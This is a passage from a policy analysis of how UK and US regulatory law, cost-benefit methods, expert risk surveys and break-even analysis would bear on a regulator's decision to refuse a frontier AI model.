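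The Employment Rights Bill, which also had important benefits that the government could not price, went through the current system. In November 2024 the RPC rated its assessment not fit for purpose because of faults in the evidence for intervening and in the choice of options, not simply because money values were missing. Parliament still passed the Bill in 2025. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that an AI department should worry more about proving a problem exists than about pricing it.

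As part of that proof, the department would have to show how much a refusal in one country lowers the risk, which would be especially hard for Britain. If a dangerous model is already on sale in the United States, a British refusal might do little to stop a terrorist from using it, while British hospitals and software firms would lose all its benefits. The department's case would be stronger for a model developed in Britain, or if other governments planned to refuse the same models.

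### Where the framework stops

The framework covers regulations that ministers make, including those they make on behalf of regulators. Independent regulators that make their own rules are only encouraged to follow it. The financial regulators, for example, are outside it, although Parliament has separately required them to set up a panel to help with their cost-benefit analysis. An AI regulator with the power to write its own tests for dangerous capabilities could also be outside the framework, unless Parliament gave it a similar requirement or it agreed to follow the framework.

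| Decision | Impact assessment | RPC scrutiny | Growth duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act that creates a power to refuse AI models | Yes | Yes, unless excluded or urgent | No |
| Ministers' regulations that cost business over £10 million a year | Yes | Yes, unless excluded or urgent | No |
| General rules made by an independent AI regulator | Recommended | No, unless it signs up | Yes, if listed |
| That regulator's refusal of one model | No | No | Yes, if listed |

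A minister's refusal of a model probably does not need an assessment, though this case is slightly harder. The procedure is designed for legislation and policy proposals, with documents to lay before Parliament. A developer might argue that a ministerial ban on its model still needs an assessment, because the definition of a regulatory provision includes provisions that take effect when a minister uses a statutory power, and does not say that they must be general.

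Ministers could also avoid some scrutiny when they update a list of forbidden capabilities. According to the UK government's *Measures that require scrutiny by the Regulatory Policy Committee*, the RPC does not normally examine changes to technical standards or to lists in an Act if the changes are necessary and follow the recommendations of the relevant independent advisory body. Its example is the classification of illegal drugs. An AI Act could do the same, with an expert body recommending new entries as capabilities advance. Costly changes would still need a final impact assessment.

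Sir Christopher Chope, a backbench MP, has introduced a Regulatory Impact Assessments Bill (2026) that would require an assessment for all government legislation, whatever its cost. It would not cover individual refusals, and backbench Bills seldom become law.

As in the US, a thorough analysis of the law would include the expected losses from refusals. Suppose five developers would each spend £1.5 million a year on tests and paperwork, a total of £7.5 million. Suppose the department also expects the regulator to block one model every five years, and each block would cost businesses £50 million in lost UK profits, an average of £10 million a year. If those profits count as a direct cost, the law would cost businesses £17.5 million a year, with more than half of that coming from refusals.

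### The growth duty

Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires a regulator to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" when it exercises a function the section covers. Setting standards, granting licences and enforcing rules can all be such functions, so the duty can apply to a decision about a single product. Ministers specify the regulators and functions by order, so the duty would not apply to a new AI regulator until they added it.

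Section 108 also requires the regulator to consider how important it is for growth that "regulatory action is taken only when it is needed" and that any action is proportionate. The regulator must consider the importance of avoiding disproportionate action, but the section does not forbid such action. Unlike the gross disproportion test in British nuclear regulation, it also does not specify how far safety may outweigh cost.

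In English law, a body that must have regard to something has to consider it genuinely and understand it correctly, but need not give it any particular weight. In 2020 the Supreme Court considered wording almost the same as the growth duty's in a case about a third runway at Heathrow airport. The Planning Act 2008 required the transport secretary to have regard to the desirability of mitigating climate change, and campaigners said that he had neglected the Paris Agreement on climate. The court upheld his policy, finding that he had taken the agreement into account and that the weight he gave it was for him to decide unless his judgement was irrational.

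The same reasoning would let an AI regulator give a small chance of catastrophe more weight than growth, but the regulator could not lawfully treat growth as irrelevant to safety decisions.

Regulators must also have regard to the duty's statutory guidance, which the government revised in 2024. The guidance describes drivers of growth, such as innovation, competition and trade, and encourages regulators to understand how their work affects these drivers. It lets each regulator balance growth against its duty to protect the public, and it does not require a priced cost-benefit analysis of every decision. A regulator would therefore need evidence of how a refusal would affect growth, but it would not need to show that the expected harm exceeded the lost growth in monetary terms.

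It is hard to tell how much the duty has changed what regulators do. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, found in *Regulating for growth* (2026) that 71 percent of the regulators surveyed reported implementing the duty, and that 78 percent of those found the 2024 guidance helpful. The auditor could not tell whether the government's recent efforts had materially affected growth, because the departments in charge did not have the data. It also counted at least ten government initiatives since 2005 to cut the cost of regulation in support of growth.

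In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026), who spent three years developing proposals for a wider Bill on regulators, doubts that the growth duty has much force, because it adds to all the other duties a regulator has. Officials who tried to count the duties of Natural England, the conservation regulator, gave up at 400. Former heads of the water and energy regulators told Carr that they had so many duties they could always find one to justify whatever they wanted to do. If so, a determined AI regulator could usually defend refusing a model, though one that wanted to avoid a fight with the developer could just as easily cite growth.

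### What a refused developer could argue

A developer could challenge a refusal through judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. The judge does not normally decide whether the model was safe. Under section 108, the developer could argue that the regulator never considered growth, misunderstood the duty, ignored the statutory guidance without good reason, or weighed the evidence in a way no reasonable regulator could have. The last argument is the hardest to win, particularly where the regulator relied on technical experts.

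Suppose a regulator blocks a coding model for six months because the model wrote working attacks on hospital software in tests. The developer submits evidence that the delay will cost it £40 million in UK sales, and offers to limit access to vetted security firms in the meantime. The regulator's decision would be easier to defend if it accepted that the losses were real, explained why limited access would not be safe enough, and set a date to review the model. It would be harder to defend if it ignored the offer, even if the evidence about the attacks was excellent. The tests of need and proportionality focus on whether something less than a refusal would be enough, which a regulator can often judge without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

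A developer might prove that the regulator made a legal error and still lose the case. Since 2015, judges in England and Wales have normally had to deny a remedy if the outcome would highly likely have been much the same without the error. A refusal that failed to mention growth could therefore stand if the danger was plainly serious. If the developer does succeed, the judge will usually send the decision back to the regulator, which can refuse the model again with better reasons.

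A developer could also argue under human rights law that the refusal interfered disproportionately with its property. Judges assess proportionality for themselves in such cases, although they give public bodies considerable room on questions of safety. The argument would be stronger for a company whose licence the regulator had withdrawn than for one that had never had a licence, because the first has an established business to lose.

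A regulator faces these legal risks mainly when it refuses a model. Someone harmed by an approved model could in principle challenge the approval, but would probably learn of the danger too late, whereas a developer knows about a refusal at once. Even a weak growth duty may therefore make officials more careful about refusing a model than about approving one.

### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The UK government plans to strengthen the duty. *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) describe a Regulating for Growth Bill that would give leading regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, a statutory mandate to prioritise growth. Ministers would issue "strategic steers" defining what growth means for each regulator, and regulators would have to report on what they had done. The government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026), published in July, promises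 a clearer legal obligation and says the steers will replace uniform guidance.

The Bill has survived a change of Chancellor, but it had not become law by late November, when Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still called it a proposal. Its effect on refusals will depend on its exact wording. The government says regulators will have to prioritise growth and must also continue to prioritise their core duties, such as safety. If the Act only requires regulators to give growth more thought, a refusal on safety grounds should remain easy to defend. If it requires them to promote growth unless there is strong evidence against doing so, a developer could ask a judge to decide whether the evidence was strong enough.

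The steers could matter more than the new duty. A minister could tell an AI regulator to accept some risk in return for faster medical research, and a developer would quote that steer in court. A minister could also help the regulator by defining growth to include avoiding disasters that would wreck the economy. *Regulating for growth* (June 2026), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who oversee public spending, found that the government had not given regulators adequate guidance on how much risk is acceptable. Without such guidance, an AI regulator would have to decide for itself how much risk of catastrophe to accept, and then defend that decision. Carr expects little from the steers, because regulators' caution builds up over many years and one document will rarely undo it.

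The Bill would also let ministers temporarily relax existing laws so that firms can test new products in real conditions, in what officials call sandboxes. HM Treasury promises in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) that these powers will be ready for use in 2027. One planned use is an "AI Growth Lab" for products that current rules hold back. Controlled trials could give a regulator better evidence about benefits and common failures, but they would provide much less about rare catastrophes, which a trial of a few months would almost certainly miss.

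The briefing notes also indicate what evidence ministers have. They put AI's contribution to UK GDP in 2025 at £11.8 billion, and report that nearly a third of the leaders of UK AI start-ups are considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital. Neither figure measures what Britain would lose if a regulator refused one frontier model. But a developer could already cite both in a submission, and the notes' section on the Bill has no comparable figures for the dangers of AI.

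### A proposal to cap policy costs

The government's target for cutting the cost of regulation covers only administrative costs, such as filling in forms and demonstrating compliance. Ministers want to reduce these by 25 percent, or £5.6 billion a year, by the end of the Parliament. In the October 2026 Budget they restored the Better Regulation Executive, a central unit that will oversee the work. The target counts the cost of paperwork for an AI licence but not the sales a developer loses when it is refused one.

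In *Taming Leviathan* (2026), John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former business minister, propose that the government also measure and control policy costs, which come from the substance of a rule. They want a published baseline within a year and, at a minimum, no overall rise in regulatory costs between July 2024 and the end of the Parliament. The government would then have to offset the cost of any new AI licensing law with savings from other rules, much as under the US regulatory budget but without the ten-for-one requirement.

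They argue that ministers face constant pressure to regulate and treat regulation as free, because the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services rather than departments' own budgets. This is a good reason to measure the costs, but a weaker reason to cap them without regard to benefits, since the benefit of preventing a catastrophe does not appear in those budgets either.

Kingman and Vadera also want stronger scrutiny by the RPC and Parliament, and a review of major measures within five years. Such a review would be useful for many rules, but it would reveal little about whether a law against rare disasters was working. Suppose that AI models have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that a licensing law halves that chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 95 percent without the law and 97.5 percent with it. Reviewers would probably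 find no catastrophe and a clear record of the law's costs, whether or not it had worked.

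## How well forgone benefits and catastrophic harms can be measured

Even that record of costs would show what firms spend and fail to earn, not what society loses when a regulator refuses a model. Economists can estimate that loss only roughly. The probability of the worst dangers is even harder to estimate, and people who have studied them closely give figures that differ more than a hundredfold. Forgone benefits can therefore be measured better than catastrophic harms, but the difference is smaller than a developer's accounts suggest.

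### From lost revenue to lost welfare

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a six-month block on its new model will cost it $4 billion in revenue (both numbers are invented). An analyst would need to adjust the revenue figure before including it in a cost-benefit analysis.

| Entry | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue the developer loses | 4.0 |
| Computing and other costs it avoids | −2.5 |
| Extra profit that rivals earn from its customers | −0.7 |
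| Value customers lose by using a worse model | +0.6 |
| Loss to society | 1.4 |

The analyst subtracts the avoided costs because the chips and engineers can do other work. The remaining $1.5 billion is the developer's lost producer surplus. Some of its customers move to rivals, whose extra profit offsets part of that loss. The customers lose only the difference in consumer surplus between the blocked model and whatever they use instead. If the rivals are foreign and the analyst counts only domestic effects, the total rises to $2.1 billion, still about half the revenue.

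Revenue can also understate the loss, because most people pay nothing for AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what users would miss. In March 2026 they offered each of about 1,900 US users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. The share who refused each sum gave them a demand curve, and the area under it gave an average value of $124.50 per user per month. They multiplied this by 12 months and 115 million adult users to get a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year. Their estimate for July 2025 was $116 billion. An update for July 2026, on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page, gives $183 billion, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

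The typical user values AI much less than the average suggests. Half of the users in March would have given it up for a month for $11.48, so a minority accounts for most of the surplus. The average may be too low, since 12 percent of users turned down even $500 and the researchers counted no value above that. It may also be too high, because the offers were hypothetical and people answer such questions loosely. Even so, the 2025 surplus was about eight times that year's worldwide consumer revenue from AI, which the researchers put at $14.2 billion based on a forecast. A regulator who looked only at developers' income would miss most of what the public gains from AI.

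### The next best model

That surplus would badly overstate the benefit forgone by refusing one model, because the researchers asked about losing every AI tool. Someone who can't use a refused model still has its predecessor and its competitors, so the forgone benefit is only the gain over the best of those. A developer's lobbyist could easily quote half a year of the full surplus, more than $90 billion, against a six-month refusal.

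Many users could switch assistants without much trouble. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US users for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* and found that four in five had tried a second assistant, while about 43 percent relied on different assistants for different tasks. But Claude was the main assistant for only 7 percent of users and had a third of the coding work, so programmers would bear most of the loss from blocking a new Claude model.

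For business customers, the next best option may be an older model from the same company. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software firms buy access to hundreds of models. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took usage from earlier Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' products. If a regulator refused the newest Sonnet model, those customers would still have the models they were using a few months before.

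*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) comes closer to measuring the quantity a regulator needs. On the website LMArena, people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Caoui used about 85,000 of these votes to estimate how much users gained from progress across all models between July 2024 and July 2025. The gain was 38 to 54 percent, or $37.40 to $52.90 per user per month. The dollar figures depend on a survey value of $98 a month for 2024, which Collis has also used. A year later, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same monthly value, which is hard to reconcile with such a large gain unless newcomers who cared less about AI lowered the average.

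Caoui's figures allow a rough estimate of what a delay would cost consumers. If a regulator froze every new release for six months, and models would otherwise have improved steadily, users would be three months behind on average during the freeze. Each would lose about $9 to $13 a month, a quarter of a year's gain. For 115 million users over six months, the total would be between $6.5 billion and $9.2 billion, a tenth or less of the $90 billion. Blocking a single model would cost consumers even less, because rivals would keep improving. The estimate leaves out business use and scientific research, which might be worth more than consumers' use of chatbots.

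A refusal can also prevent less harm if the model or a comparable one is already available elsewhere, for example if Britain refused a dangerous model already on sale in the United States. The forgone benefits and the avoidable harms are both largest when a model is far ahead of everything else on sale, which is also when data from existing models are least useful for estimating them.

### Delay and permanent loss

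A temporary refusal usually postpones benefits. If a model would help researchers find a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would result in about 5,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented. Those deaths are permanent losses, but an analyst who counted the drug's whole future value as lost would overstate the harm from the refusal many times over.

A delay can be nearly as bad for the developer as a ban. The most popular model on OpenRouter typically kept first place for only a few months, so a model that waits half a year may be out of date when it goes on sale. The developer could truthfully say that the refusal had destroyed the model's commercial value, even though most users had moved on to a better model.

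### Activity and finished work

Usage data can make the benefits look larger than they are. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The study matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similar programmer from a year earlier, then compared how the two groups' work changed. Together, the tools, which ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of saved code changes by 180 percent, the number of projects by 50 percent and releases of finished software by only 30 percent. In four large app stores, the study found more new apps but no increase in their use during the first three months after launch.

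Comparing 180 percent with 30 percent slightly exaggerates the gap between code changes and releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, code changes rose by 140 percent, still far more than the 30 percent rise in releases.

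The study attributes the gap to the need for people to review the code and prepare it for launch. If a company offered a regulator its coding statistics as proof of forgone benefits, most of the work counted would never have reached a customer. The study does not cover software that firms write for their own use, where the gains could be bigger.

Economists also disagree about AI's effect on the whole economy. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.66 percent over ten years. It attributes the disagreement among forecasters to their assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it, and how much firms invest in the other things they need to use it.

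### Asking experts about catastrophe

Researchers who want to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe have no past cases to count, so they mostly ask people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Rose Hadshar later described in a post written with the institute. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts and then spent months trying to persuade one another. By the end, the median expert on AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

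The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, as it reports in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Both groups were intelligent and argued at length, yet neither moved far towards the other, so a regulator can't expect a few more months of study to produce an agreed number.

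Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on whom researchers ask. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent for extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent from a Harvard audience that answered a very similar question before an event about AI risk. That mean was probably high in part because worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

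Public statements by individuals are even harder to compare because they use different time frames and assumptions. Klainerman (2026) collects several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, including one from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

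A newer panel considered smaller disasters over a shorter period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. For 18 of 24 types of risk, the panel gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people. With practical precautions, five types remained above 10 percent.

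These numbers are much higher than the tournament's partly because the panel used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. The panel counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something without a price, such as democracy. At $10 million a life, somewhat below the figure US agencies use, a million deaths comes to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. One expert thinking of a terrible cyberattack and another thinking of a pandemic could therefore give the same answer. The types of risk also overlap, so adding the percentages together would count some risks twice. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert beliefs, which nobody has calibrated against real events.

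Forecasts also vary with how a question is worded and when it is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that different phrasings produce substantially different answers, and that researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers many questions about AI's future, found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so choosing better experts would remove only some of it.

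Nearly all these surveys, like the $172 billion figure, cover AI in general, whereas a regulator needs to know how much one refusal changes the risk.

### Threat models

A threat model gets closer to that difference by dividing an attack into steps and asking how a particular capability changes each one. For criminals who break into hospital networks, a simple version is:

annual loss = criminal groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

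Suppose 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $20 million. The annual loss is $200 million. If a new model attracts ten more groups and raises the success rate to 8 percent, the loss becomes $384 million, so the model adds $184 million. With the same ten extra groups, the model adds $88 million at a 6 percent success rate and $280 million at 10 percent. The range is wide, but an analyst can check the starting figures against insurers' and hospitals' records of real attacks, and tests of the model can provide evidence about the success rate.

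There are far fewer records of biological attacks, so analysts rely on exercises and forecasts. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. Today's models are much stronger, so that result is weak evidence of how much they would help an attacker.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to about 0.4 percent if strong safeguards were also in place, including compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.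 The extra 1.2 percentage points without those safeguards amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

This is the most useful kind of estimate for a regulator, because it links the danger to a capability that a laboratory can test. It also suggests that an alternative to refusal might remove most of the added risk. But the extra deaths come from the capability, so refusing a model prevents them only if no other available model has it. Most of the experts expected models to reach that level after 2030, but a model released in 2025 already had.

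### "Dark Speculation"

A threat model can only cover attacks that somebody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to identify more. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI disasters. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each disaster is and what it would cost. Officials combine the results, and the teams repeat the process with new and revised stories.

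The proposal builds on a federal terrorism insurance programme that already requires US insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. With that much detail, an insurer can look up which of its customers have buildings and staff downwind, which it could not do if asked only about "radiological terrorism".

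Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which disasters arrive at random and each causes a random loss. In its simplest form, the expected annual loss from one kind of disaster is its yearly rate multiplied by its average cost. An analyst who relies only on history sees no AI catastrophes and so estimates zero. If a team instead describes ten distinct disasters, and underwriters give each a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and an average cost of $50 billion, the expected loss is:

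10 × 0.001 × $50 billion = $500 million a year

The method can also lower an estimate, because it requires turning a vague fear into a chain of events, and underwriters may find some of the links implausible. This is a good reason to keep the underwriters separate from the storytellers, who may become attached to their stories.

The terrorism exercise is a precedent for having insurers estimate losses but not probabilities, because they estimate only what the bomb would cost. Underwriters have no claims history for an AI catastrophe, and may estimate its probability no better than the forecasters who ended up a hundredfold apart. The proposal looks stronger as a way to estimate losses and find neglected dangers than as a way to settle probabilities.

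### Three meanings of "unquantifiable"

People who call a danger unquantifiable may mean any of three things, and a regulator should respond to them differently.

| Situation | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts have estimates, but the range is wide | Hospital break-ins that a new model makes easier | Publish the range and collect data to narrow it |
| Experts can describe the event but disagree about its probability | An AI system escapes human control | Show how the decision changes as the probability changes |
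| Nobody has imagined the event | None, by definition | Commission new scenarios and keep the power to withdraw the model |

A wide range is still an estimate, and it can be enough to justify a refusal. If a model adds between $88 million and $280 million a year in hospital losses, a refusal that costs $20 million is justified on those losses alone, even at the low end of the range. The EPA treated a wide range as no estimate when it dropped its dollar figures for the health effects of turbine emissions.

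Economists call disagreement about probability Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the speed of technical change. The average of 0.12 percent and 20 percent is about 10 percent, which neither group believes. It is more honest to report both estimates and then ask how high the probability would have to be to justify the refusal. That threshold may be low enough, or high enough, to make the dispute irrelevant.

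No one can assign a probability to an event that no one has imagined. The possibility of such events is a reason for general caution, but a weak reason to refuse one model rather than another, unless that model is unusually capable or unusually hard to withdraw. The developer's submission omits unimagined benefits as well as unimagined harms, and those benefits may include the best uses of a new model.

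### Who supplies the numbers

Interested parties can document forgone benefits more easily than catastrophic harms. Developers have financial accounts, usage logs and grateful customers, and they can pay for a survey of 2,000 people within weeks. They also hold many of the test results that show what a model can do, so the evidence of danger depends partly on the company that wants to limit it.

Other people have interests too. Rivals gain from a refusal, and researchers who study catastrophic risk may have chosen the subject because they were already worried. Zou works for the company Profound, and Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. These connections do not make the figures wrong, and both studies explain their methods in enough detail for a regulator to repeat the surveys with its own questions.

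A regulator could ask the developer what its customers would use instead of the model, rather than accept revenue as a measure of loss. It could check the answer against where customers went during past outages. OpenRouter also lets firms choose a fallback model in advance, so its records contain direct evidence of what they consider next best. The regulator could also compare the developer's claims with what the developer has told investors about competition. Where a limited release is safe, the regulator could have the developer give access to a random selection of approved customers first, then count finished products or correct diagnoses among customers with and without access.

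To estimate the danger, the regulator could test the model itself and publish its rules for choosing experts before it knows their opinions. It could word each question in two ways, and ask the experts to estimate the risk both if it refuses the model and if it doesn't. It could also include questions that will be settled soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has begun to do this, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions about financial losses from cybercrime and about when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Within a few years, the regulator would know which experts had forecast these events well. It would still have to guess whether skill at predicting cybercrime carries over to predicting disasters that have never happened.

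## Break-even analysis: how likely a catastrophe must be to justify refusal

A regulator that cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe can still calculate how high it would have to be for a refusal to be worth its cost. Economists call this break-even or threshold analysis. White House guidance recommends it for benefits that agencies cannot price, and US security agencies have used it for counterterrorism rules since the September 2001 attacks. A regulator using it does not have to prove that a model is dangerous, but still has to show that the probability of catastrophe exceeds this threshold, which may be small.

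### The calculation

Let p be the probability that a catastrophe follows if the regulator lets a model go on sale, and let L be the loss it would cause. The expected loss is p × L. A refusal removes only part of that risk, because the same disaster might happen with another model. If e is the share of the risk that the refusal removes, it prevents an expected loss of e × p × L. It also costs society the forgone benefits, B. The refusal is worth its cost if e × p × L is greater than B, so the break-even probability is:

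p* = B / (e × L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that refusal would forgo $10 billion in benefits, the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, and refusal would halve the risk. At $10 million a life, $5 trillion is the value of 500,000 lives.

p* = $10 billion / (0.5 × $5,000 billion) = 0.004 = 0.4 percent

The refusal is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.4 percent. If rivals would soon release an equal model, e might fall to 0.1, which would raise the threshold to 2 percent. If the loss were ten times larger, either threshold would be a tenth as high.

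| Share of risk removed (e) | Loss of $500 billion | Loss of $5 trillion | Loss of $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | Over 100% | 20% | 2% |

A threshold above 100 percent means that the refusal would not be worth its cost even if the catastrophe were certain.

Refusals also prevent ordinary harms, and an analyst should subtract those from B before dividing. The invented ledger for a six-month block, for example, left a net cost of $2.6 billion. With a loss of $5 trillion and an e of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.1 percent. The reader can then ask whether the chance of a biological attack or a similar disaster is above 1 in 1,000, instead of weighing $2.6 billion against a row with no figure.

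### What Circular A-4 asks for

The current version of Circular A-4, the White House guidance on cost-benefit analysis, dates from September 2003. It tells agencies to express benefits in money where they can, to give other figures where they cannot, and otherwise to describe the effects in words. If effects that are not expressed in money are likely to be important, the agency should carry out a threshold analysis. For benefits, the question is "How small could the value of the non-quantified benefits be" before the rule's net benefits fall to zero. The agency should also say which of these effects matter most and why, and explain its choice if they affected the decision.

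This instruction followed a dispute about how much such effects should count. The draft guidelines warned agencies not to use them as "trump cards", especially where the measured net benefits overwhelmingly favoured one option. The advocacy group Center for Effective Government, in its *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, read this as a rule that agencies had "better monetize" anything they wanted counted. It cited an Environmental Protection Agency rule on power plants, whose cooling systems kill fish. The agency had priced only the fish that people would otherwise have caught and sold, less than 20 percent of those killed, and relied on the rest to argue for a fairly strict standard. According to the group's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making*, OIRA made the agency choose a weaker option that had higher net benefits when only the priced fish were counted.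 In a threshold analysis, the agency would have calculated how much the unpriced fish had to be worth to justify the stricter standard.

Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the Biden administration replaced the 2003 text in November 2023 and the Trump administration rescinded the replacement in January 2025. The order that created the ten-for-one regulatory budget also restored the 2003 text. No later revision appears to have replaced it.

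Both versions of Circular A-4 recommended break-even analysis, but the 2023 revision was more cautious about totals that left out some effects. The old version said that when agencies can price every effect, cost-benefit analysis gives a "clear" indication of the most efficient option. OMB's marked-up draft (2023) deleted the word "clear" and warned that relying on a materially incomplete monetary analysis could mislead. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the final version dropped that warning but still said that such an analysis might summarise an option's net benefits inadequately. Kenkel, commenting on the draft, objected that its treatment of unpriced effects departed from standard practice.

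The numerical differences mattered more for a refusal. The 2003 text uses discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, and the 2023 text used 2 percent. In the worked example, the threshold probability for a catastrophe 30 years away is 0.7 percent at a 2 percent discount rate and 3 percent at a 7 percent rate. For a catastrophe three years away, the thresholds are 0.42 and 0.49 percent. Most of the danger from a model released today probably comes in the next few years, before better models replace it, so the change of rate should seldom decide whether to refuse one.

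The choice of whose losses to count could matter more. The 2003 text directs agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. The 2023 text gave them more room to include effects abroad in the main estimate. Most victims of a worldwide pandemic would live outside the United States, so excluding them makes L much smaller and p* much higher. Excluding foreign customers from B lowers p*, but probably by less, because Americans' share of a US model's benefits is likely to be larger than their share of a pandemic's deaths.

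The circular does not normally apply to a decision to refuse a single model, but a regulator could still choose to use the method, and a developer or a White House official could do the same calculation on their own.

### Security rules after September 2001

Terrorism posed much the same problem for US agencies as AI does. The worst attacks are rare, the attackers adapt, and a successful rule leaves no record of what it prevented. In February 2003, OMB used its *Draft 2003 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits* (2003) to ask the public how agencies could better analyse homeland security rules. Over the following years, break-even analysis became a common method.

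One such rule required people entering the United States by land from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or another approved document. Many had previously needed only to show a driving licence or state their citizenship. In 2008 Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette, of the research organisation RAND, calculated how effective the rule would need to be by solving the formula for e instead of p. They used a commercial model, built for insurers, that put expected US losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how deaths and injuries were valued. The rule would cover its cost if it reduced those losses by 7 to 13 percent, which implies a cost of roughly $350 million a year. If the true risk were half as large, the required reduction would double to 14 to 26 percent.

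The rule was worth having if checking documents at land borders could reduce terrorism losses by about a tenth, but the calculation did not address whether it could. Some evidence was available. All 19 hijackers of September 2001 had entered the country through airports, with visas. Ahmed Ressam, who tried to bring explosives from Canada in 1999 to attack Los Angeles airport, carried a genuine Canadian passport in a false name. Neither case rules out a reduction of a tenth, since the rule might have deterred others or made forged papers easier to spot. But an official relying on the threshold would have had to make that argument.

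Critics of US security spending complain that agencies often stated break-even thresholds without testing them. Political scientist John Mueller and engineer Mark Stewart tested one in 2011, for full-body scanners at US airports. They assumed that the scanners cost $1.2 billion a year, that a bomb on an airliner would cause between $2 billion and $50 billion in losses, and that scanners would remove 5 to 10 percent of the risk. On average, the scanners had to stop more than one otherwise successful attack every two years to be worth their cost. No passenger has brought down an airliner with a hidden bomb on a flight from a US airport since 2001, even in the years before scanners were common, so attacks seem too rare to meet that threshold.

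The agencies may have had little to check their thresholds against. In 2010 a National Research Council committee reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis and found none of it yet adequate to support the department's decisions, except for the analysis of natural disasters. An AI regulator that adopted break-even analysis without developing its own ability to assess threats would probably have the same problem.

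Break-even analysis worked much better for a 2012 Justice Department rule on sexual abuse in prisons. The department estimated that the rule would cost about $470 million a year and would break even if it spared about 1,700 people a year from abuse. Surveys suggested that more than 200,000 people were abused each year. A reduction of less than 1 percent would therefore justify the cost, and officials could reasonably believe that better screening, training and reporting would achieve it. The department did not need a precise forecast, because it knew the size of the problem and the required improvement was small.

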